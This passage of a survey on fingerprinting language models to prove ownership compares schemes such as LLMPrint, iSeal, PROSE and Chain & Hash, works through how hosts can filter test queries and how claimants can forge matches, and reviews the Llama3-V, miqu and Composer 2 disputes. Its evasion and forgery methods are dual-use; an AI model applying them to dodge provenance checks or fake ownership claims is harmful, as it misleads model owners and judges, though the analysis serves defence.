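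Mistaking an ordinary query for a test also hurts the host more in an ownership dispute. In an integrity check, the host sends suspected tests to the original model, so a customer whose query is wrongly flagged still gets a good answer. A host that is hiding a copy has to refuse the query or answer it with a different model. If one query in 10,000 is a test, a filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary queries refuses or reroutes about 100 of them for every test.

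### Queries that pass as ordinary text

A simple way to find odd queries is to measure their *perplexity*, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

*Construction-Driven Injection* says that a host might use a perplexity filter. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. Measured with a Llama 3 chat model, *KinGuard*'s queries, which come from narrative texts, have a perplexity of 14.6. The perplexity is 86 for Chain & Hash, 1,048 for Instructional Fingerprinting and 11,249 for ProFLingo, which searches for meaningless prefixes much as TRAP does.

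Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint's 300 optimised prompts against two detectors of prompt injection, an attack that uses text to override a model's instructions. DataSentinel, which uses a fine-tuned language model, let 95.0 per cent of the prompts through. A perplexity filter that Hu and colleagues set to flag about one in 1,000 ordinary exam questions let 80.7 per cent through.

The remaining prompts were enough for the test. With text answers alone, LLMPrint flagged 94.4 per cent of post-trained Llama-3-8B descendants both without a detector and behind DataSentinel, and 92.2 per cent behind the perplexity filter. It flagged no unrelated model in any of these cases.

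This experiment scores only the prompts that passed, so it applies to a host that openly rejects the others. If the host silently sent them to an unrelated model, the owner would have to score all 300 answers. Derived models agreed with the owner's model on about 60 per cent of prompts and unrelated ones on 14 per cent, and the estimated cutoff was 27 per cent. An average derived model would therefore stay above the cutoff until the host diverted roughly 70 per cent of the prompts.

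A filter built specifically for LLMPrint might recognize its test queries, because every prompt begins with the same instruction to output a random word. The text-only version also sends each prompt 100 times, which is conspicuous whatever the prompt contains. Neither detector was designed to look for these signs.

Hu and colleagues also tested hosts that tried to remove the fingerprint from Llama-3-8B descendants that LLMPrint had flagged. The test still caught 96.7 per cent of these models when the host knew only the general method. It caught 16.7 per cent when the host also knew the search settings and the opening instruction, and none when the host had the actual prompts and word pairs. Hu and colleagues call the second case stronger than realistic, but their paper prints the instruction and most of the settings, so an owner who uses LLMPrint should choose a different instruction and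 keep it secret.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested a more general filter that used GPT-5 mini to judge whether a query or reply belonged to a fingerprint check. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3 per cent of ordinary texts. It flagged the queries and replies of Instructional Fingerprinting, but none of the French questions used for their own watermark or the natural questions used by the Perinucleus method. It flagged a relatively small share of the replies from those two methods.

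The judge had no information about which subject the owner had chosen. A host that knew the subject was French, for example, could block every question in French, but it would then stop serving its French-speaking customers. An English-only service would lose very little by doing this, so the protection depends on how much the host needs to answer questions on the chosen subject.

### Encrypted queries and damaged replies

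*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses two other threats: a host that alters its replies, and one that learns a test query in one dispute and shares it with others. The scheme adds a registration authority and a judge, and the owner has to trust both.

The authority draws a secret key of 32 hexadecimal characters, which has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values. The key fixes the weights of a small encoder, a program that turns ordinary text into a scrambled string. The owner then trains the model to reply to the scrambled string with the original text, written in an error-correcting code. To test a service, the judge sends a scrambled text, decodes the reply and compares the result with the original using BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the judge concludes that the service uses a copy of the owner's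 model.

The error correction uses a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundant symbols to a message. If a message of $n$ symbols becomes a codeword of $N$ symbols, the decoder can repair up to

$$t=\left\lfloor\frac{N-n}{2}\right\rfloor$$

wrong symbols. With 100 message symbols and 140 in the codeword, it can repair 20. This guarantee covers symbols that change in place. Deleting one word near the beginning shifts everything after it, which can put far more than 20 symbols in the wrong position.

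The evidence for deletions and rewording therefore comes from experiments. Xiong and colleagues report that all their checks succeeded on 12 models despite more than ten kinds of attack, including deleting words, swapping in synonyms and paraphrasing replies. Training a model to forget one disclosed query and its reply didn't remove the fingerprint either, whereas two older schemes quickly lost theirs. The judge also uses a new text for each dispute, so blocking an old query doesn't help the host.

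But the attacks in these experiments target the weights and the replies, not the queries. A scrambled string looks nothing like a customer's question, so a host might recognise it and deflect it. Error correction can't then recover a reply the model never wrote. By default, the judge uses only one text, so if a host deflected 90 per cent of such queries, the test would fail at least nine times in ten.

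The planted behaviour can also reduce the model's ability. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, three of the four models with published scores lost between one and three percentage points, but Mistral-7B's score fell from 64 to 55 per cent.

### Ordinary questions with the evidence in the answers

PROSE, by Sun and colleagues, instead looks in answers to ordinary questions for the sentence structures that serve as its mark. In the mathematics version, the marked Qwen2.5-3B gave a matching structure in 98 of 100 answers, and in none of 500 answers on five other benchmarks. In a medical version, 94 to 96 of 100 answers matched, depending on the model.

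The owner needs more than 22 matches in 100 answers, so a host would have to deflect about 78 per cent of the test questions to avoid detection. If it couldn't tell them from customers' questions, it would have to deflect the same share of all mathematics queries. Sun and colleagues argue that test questions and customers' questions are indistinguishable in form and intent, but their main experiments don't include a query filter. Their mathematics questions come from GSM8K, a public collection of school problems, so a host could recognise them by their text. An owner can avoid this by writing new questions.

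Natural wording doesn't hide when queries arrive or which account sends them. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* notes that its filters didn't use timing or account history, which a real host could. A new account that sends 100 mathematics problems in ten minutes may stand out even if each problem looks normal.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also makes a test harder to spot by sending each ordinary prompt only once. The verifier collects many answers to the prompt from a trusted copy of the model and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The test helps a customer check whether a service runs the open-weight model it advertises, but like other tests for an identical model, it doesn't suit an owner who wants to prove copying.

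### Recommendations and later schemes

In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, from September 2025, Nasery and a partly different team defeated most of ten published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. They recommend that test queries be indistinguishable from users' queries and that planted responses not stand out in the model's output probabilities. They also say the check should not depend on the model reciting memorised text exactly. Fingerprints should be independent of one another, and a host should not be able to discover them by prompting the model.

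| Recommendation | iSeal | KinGuard | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural queries | no | yes, judged by perplexity | yes, by design |
| Inconspicuous output probabilities | open | open | open |
| No exact recitation | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent and hard to discover | mostly | partly | no |

The second row is still an open question because tests of perplexity, guessed keys and altered replies don't measure it. In the last row, iSeal has the best evidence. Random strings never triggered its fingerprint, and neither did strings made with wrong keys, including one key that was almost correct. A probe for fixed planted responses found nothing in KinGuard, but the same probe exposed Instructional Fingerprinting every time and Chain & Hash half the time.

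PROSE does not meet the fourth recommendation because all its test questions rely on the same private templates, and the structures appear in nearly every answer on the chosen subject. A host that asks questions on that subject will see the structures, even if it doesn't know which ones the test checks for. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that someone who observed many checks might infer some of the templates and filter or rewrite the answers.

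*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) tries to make its queries statistically close to natural text, but it relies on an exact match at the start of the reply, which doesn't meet the third recommendation.

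## How strong is a match as evidence of ownership?

Even when a test gets past the host's filters and every key matches, the result doesn't settle who owns the model. A match may support three separate claims: that the two models are related, that the suspect model derives from the claimant's and not the reverse, and that the claimant owns the original. ("Claimant" is the safer word here, because the party running the test may not be the owner.)

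| Test result | Are the models related? | Which model came first? | Does the claimant own the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar answers | yes, if independent models trained on similar data score lower | no evidence | no evidence |
| Similar weights | yes | no evidence | no evidence |
| Matches on planted keys | yes | the claimant's, if the keys are genuine | only with dated records |
| Correlation with a training order | yes | the one trained in that order | only with proof that the claimant did that training |

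Planted keys show which model was copied from which, because they add something the original model lacked. If a claimant copies the host's model and plants keys in the copy, the host's own model still won't respond to them. Russinovich and colleagues apply this to a chain of models. One company publishes a model, a second fine-tunes it, and a third fine-tunes the second company's version. The first two companies may both find their keys in the third company's model. The first can show that its claim is older by demonstrating its keys on the second company's model. Under this rule, ownership goes to whoever has a valid fingerprint on the earliest public version. That works badly for an owner who never published the model, because the earliest public version may be the thief's.

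Proof of derivation also doesn't establish that the host did anything wrong. The host may have a licence, or it may forward its customers' questions to the claimant's own API, in which case the answers match even though nobody has copied any weights. Shao and colleagues point out that when a service combines several models, a match doesn't reveal which one is derived or how much it contributed to the answer.

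### Fingerprints collected afterwards

A dishonest claimant can fake a match without planting anything in the model. Anyone with an account can send a chat service thousands of strange questions, keep the few that get strange answers, and present them as secret keys. The service's answers will then match the expected ones, because the claimant copied those from the service.

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets out four checks for a judge in an ownership dispute. The judge confirms that the claimant's own model gives the expected answers, that the suspect model gives them too, and that the claimant made a valid cryptographic commitment to the model and the keys. If the accused party also made a commitment, the claimant's must have an earlier date. The paper studied image classifiers, but the checks suit any test made of queries and expected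 answers.

Without the date, the other checks are easy to pass, because a dishonest claimant can fine-tune a model to give the same strange answers and then commit to it.

### How Chain & Hash assigns the responses

Chain & Hash, the planted fingerprint by Russinovich and colleagues, takes the choice of response away from the claimant. The owner builds it in four steps:

1. Write a set $Q$ of ten questions.
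2. Compile a numbered list $R$ of 256 possible responses, such as "Sure", "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question $q_i$, join the question, the whole set and the whole list into one string, and compute its hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.
4. Divide the hash by 256 and use the remainder to pick a response from the list:

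$$j_i = H(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256.$$

The owner then trains the model on the ten pairs. In a dispute, the owner hands over the questions and the list, and anyone can recompute which response belongs to which question. Changing one letter of one question changes all ten hashes, so a claimant can't adjust one pair without affecting the others.

Now take a forger who has put ten questions to somebody else's service and included its ten answers in the list of 256. For each question, the hash picks the service's actual answer with probability 1/256. The probability that it does so for all ten is

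$$\left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^{10} = 2^{-80} \approx 8\times10^{-25}.$$

Russinovich and colleagues give this bound as the reason that forgery is infeasible. But their test accepts two matches out of ten, and a forger reaches two matches with probability

$$1-\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{10}-10\cdot\frac{1}{256}\left(\frac{255}{256}\right)^{9}\approx 0.00067,$$

or about once in 1,500 attempts. Failed attempts cost almost nothing. The forger can swap two entries in the list, which changes every hash, and try again without sending the service another query. The table shows how long this would take on average at a million attempts a second. The last column gives the chance that an honest owner passes if each planted key independently works 90 per cent of the time.

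| Matches required | Forger's chance per attempt | Average time to forge | Honest owner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1 in 1,500 | about a thousandth of a second | over 99.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 1 in 4.4 billion | 74 minutes | over 99.9% |
| 10 of 10 | 1 in $1.2\times10^{24}$ | 38 billion years | 35% |

The hash alone therefore prevents forgery only at cutoffs that many honest owners would fail, especially after the host has fine-tuned the model. The list also has a loophole, because a reply counts as a match if it begins with the assigned response, so one reply could match both "That's" and "That's correct". A judge should reject any list in which one response is the beginning of another.

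### What a date can and can't prevent

A dated commitment stops the forger in this example. If the claimant had to fix the questions and the list before the suspect service existed, there were no answers to copy. But a claimant could still register many sets and reveal only one that happened to match. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that an unrelated model gives any particular planted response less than once in 1,000 queries. At a rate of one in 1,000, an unrelated model would pass the two-match test about once in 22,000 tries. A claimant who had registered 22,000 sets could therefore expect about one to match by luck, so whoever keeps the register also needs to limit, or at least record, the number of sets.

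Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem that a date doesn't solve. In their attack, a dishonest claimant looks for *transferable adversarial examples*, slightly altered images that many separately trained classifiers get wrong in the same way. The claimant commits to these images and their wrong labels, then waits for other people to train classifiers on similar data. Those classifiers appear to be stolen because they make the same mistakes. The attack succeeded against all the ownership schemes Liu and colleagues evaluated, and against the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports that even a simple method of making such images is enough to claim some independent models.

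Something similar could work against Chain & Hash, because many of its 256 responses are ordinary ways to begin an answer. Before any suspect model exists, a claimant could write ten questions that most chat models answer with "Sure" or "Absolutely", then rearrange the list until the hash assigns the usual answer to two of them. By the calculation above, this would take about 1,500 attempts. The resulting list would have a valid hash and an accurate date, and would match a large share of chat models.

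A verifier can test the claimed keys by sending them to models that the claimant can't have trained. If unrelated models also give the expected responses, the keys aren't evidence of ownership, whatever their date.

### Revealing keys uses them up

A claimant who proves a case in public has to reveal the keys, and any host that took the model can then block those questions or train the model to answer them differently. With Chain & Hash, the claimant can't reveal only a few pairs, because checking even one hash requires all ten questions and the full list of responses. An owner who expects more than one dispute therefore needs several separate chains.

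A trusted third party can reduce the loss by holding the keys and running the test in private. The host then has to accept a verdict based on questions it hasn't seen, which is hard to justify if the third party works for the claimant. A workable compromise might be for a court-appointed expert to show the keys to both sides' experts, who would have to keep them secret.

Disclosure does less harm to the training-order test, because Kuditipudi and colleagues designed it not to depend on secrecy. Developers may still be unwilling to publish their training data, for commercial reasons or fear of copyright claims. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that these developers disclose part of the record, such as the order in which the model was trained on Wikipedia articles, so that an outsider can repeat the test on that part.

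### Calibrated cutoffs and exact p-values

Most tests based on answers need a cutoff score, and Liu and colleagues describe three ways to choose it. A judge can train several independent models and use the highest score among them, but this makes false claims easier because the next independent model may score higher still. The judge can instead train several imitations of the claimant's model on its answers and use the lowest score among those. This protects innocent hosts but lets a thief escape by weakening the match a little. The third option, which Liu and colleagues consider the most sensible in practice, is to use the average score over both groups.

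All of these depend on which models the judge includes. That choice can cause serious errors, as it did with the two Pythia models in Model Provenance Testing. The table gives the similarity scores that Kuditipudi and colleagues measured between Pythia-1.4b and other models. The last column gives the result of the training-order test, using the order of Pythia-1.4b's training data.

| Model compared with Pythia-1.4b | Similarity of answers | p-value from training order |
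|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for chat | 0.821 | not reported |
| Separately trained on nearly the same data | 0.798 | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned on software documentation | 0.771 | $7\times10^{-9}$ |
| Ten models from other families | 0.488–0.645 | not reported |

No similarity cutoff could accept both fine-tuned versions and reject the separately trained model. The training-order test separates the two models for which both figures exist by a wide margin.

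Kuditipudi and colleagues also report that, in another test based on similar answers, two versions of Mistral 7B, which they treat as independent, shared 70 per cent of the target responses. None of the first version's fine-tuned descendants shared as many with it.

The false p-value for the two Pythia models, about 0.00001, shows how calibration can produce unjustified confidence. The independent model scored more than four standard deviations above the average of the ten reference models, which would be very rare if the scores of all independent models followed the same bell curve. But none of the ten came from the Pythia family, so they could not show how similar two models become when they share training data. Without the bell-curve assumption, a score above all ten reference models supports a p-value no lower than 1 in 11.

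The training-order test avoids this problem because it compares the claimed order with shuffled versions of it, which take very little compute to produce. Adding a reference model to a calibrated test, by contrast, may require a whole training run.

Very small p-values also matter to an owner who tests many services. If the owner runs a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate on 1,000 services that don't use its model, it should expect ten false matches. With a p-value cutoff of $10^{-8}$, the chance of any false match is at most 1 in 100,000.

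Even an exact p-value depends on a genuine training record. A dishonest claimant could collect some texts, sort them by the log-probability the suspect model assigns to each, and present the sorted list as a training order. The correlation would be nearly perfect. The p-value is valid only if a random shuffle fixed the order independently of the suspect model, so the claimant needs a dated commitment here as well. It would also help if the judge could confirm that the claimant's own model shows the same order.

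### Distillation

A match with a distilled model is a false positive if the claimant alleges copied weights, but not if the claimant alleges copied behaviour. Liu and colleagues count a model as stolen if somebody built it by querying the original, so by their definition the match is correct.

Behavioural tests can't reliably distinguish distillation from copying, since both PROSE and Wu and colleagues' multiple-choice test respond to distilled models as well as copies. Planted question-and-answer pairs are less likely to carry over to a distilled model, because the odd responses would have to appear in its training data.

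Kuditipudi and colleagues report no experiment with distillation for the training-order test. They could detect a model's training order in text it had written, given enough of it, so there is some reason to expect that a new model trained on a great deal of such text might pick up a faint trace of the same pattern. A low p-value would then correctly indicate that the new model depends on the claimant's training run, but it wouldn't prove that anyone copied the weights. Comparing the weights, as Zhu and colleagues do, is the better way to settle that question.

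### Three public disputes

The best-known recent disputes ended with statements from the people involved, though technical evidence usually prompted them.

| Case | Seen in the model's behaviour | Seen in files or metadata | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V and MiniCPM, 2024 | the same unusual skill, with the same mistakes | matching structure, configuration and nearly identical weights | an apology, though it conceded less than the evidence suggested |
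| "miqu" and Mistral, 2024 | strong test results | the prompt format; the weights | confirmation by Mistral's chief executive |
| Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, 2026 | little or nothing | a model name in network traffic; the tokenizer | confirmation by Cursor |

At the end of May 2024, a team of students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Developers soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. According to Yicai Global, the two models had the same structure and configuration file, and Llama3-V could also read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts, and made the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

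The bamboo slips worked as an unusually good natural fingerprint. In TMTPost's *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model*, Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua says that his team scanned and labelled the slips itself and never published the data. Training on the same public files therefore can't explain why both models made the same mistakes. The private data is also evidence of which model came first. The match could still have come from distillation, because anyone could have used the published MiniCPM model to label images of the slips.

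The reported similarity between the two models' weights makes distillation an unlikely explanation. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the weights looked like random noise, with an average near zero and a standard deviation of 0.0014. In another account, BestHub says the MiniCPM weights ran in Llama3-V's code after somebody renamed the variables, and that adding a little noise to the weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. These reports are second-hand, but if the figures are right, separate training can't plausibly explain them.

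Two of the students admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, Dannie Peng reported in the *South China Morning Post*. They apologised on 3 June for failing to credit its developers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). Admitting to a similar architecture is a much smaller admission than admitting to copied weights, so the main evidence of copying is still the files.

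**miqu.** In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Gao (2024), in *[Miqu-1–70b] Where does Miqu come from?*, describes how users pointed to its prompt format as a clue to its origin. It also did very well in users' tests, and The Decoder reports that some people suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately. The prompt format and the test results were both weak evidence, because anyone can train a model on another company's prompt format, and a high score doesn't show where a model came from.

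Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of a customer had leaked an old Mistral model. VentureBeat quotes him as calling it "quantised (and watermarked)". In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, users wondered whether quantization had removed the watermark. One replied that the version Mistral gave its partners was already quantized. Mensch's statement, rather than a published test of the watermark, settled where the model came from.

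The case also shows why derivation and ownership need separate proof. Mistral built the leaked model, miqu, by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues' weight test correctly links it to Llama 2 70B. Someone with only that result could have named Meta as the source and missed Mistral. To support its claim, Mistral would have needed evidence of what its retraining added.

In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. VentureBeat reports that a developer routed Cursor's network traffic through a program on his computer and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The name suggested that Cursor had used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It appeared in a request sent by Cursor's software, so it was metadata, not model output. Cursor could have changed the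 name at any time, and it soon blocked this kind of inspection.

*What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, by cozypet, reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining found that Composer 2 used the same tokenizer as Kimi and concluded that it was almost certainly a fine-tuned version of Kimi. A shared tokenizer doesn't justify that much certainty, since a developer can train a new model with a published tokenizer. But Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the company chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model, continued its pretraining mainly on code and then applied reinforcement learning that updated all the weights.

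Composer 2 is therefore a derived model, even though Cursor did most of the training. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor's estimate that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power. Composer 2 was not stolen, however. Moonshot's head of pretraining at first asked publicly why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees, but Moonshot later said that Cursor had access through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. The head of pretraining had identified the model correctly but misjudged whether Cursor was allowed to use it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor later built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5 in the same way.

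If nobody admits the model's origin, a dispute can remain unresolved even with access to the weights, as with the open model that may descend from Qwen-2.5. The accounts of these disputes mention no court ruling on fingerprint evidence, so they don't show how a judge would weigh a p-value against a host's denial.
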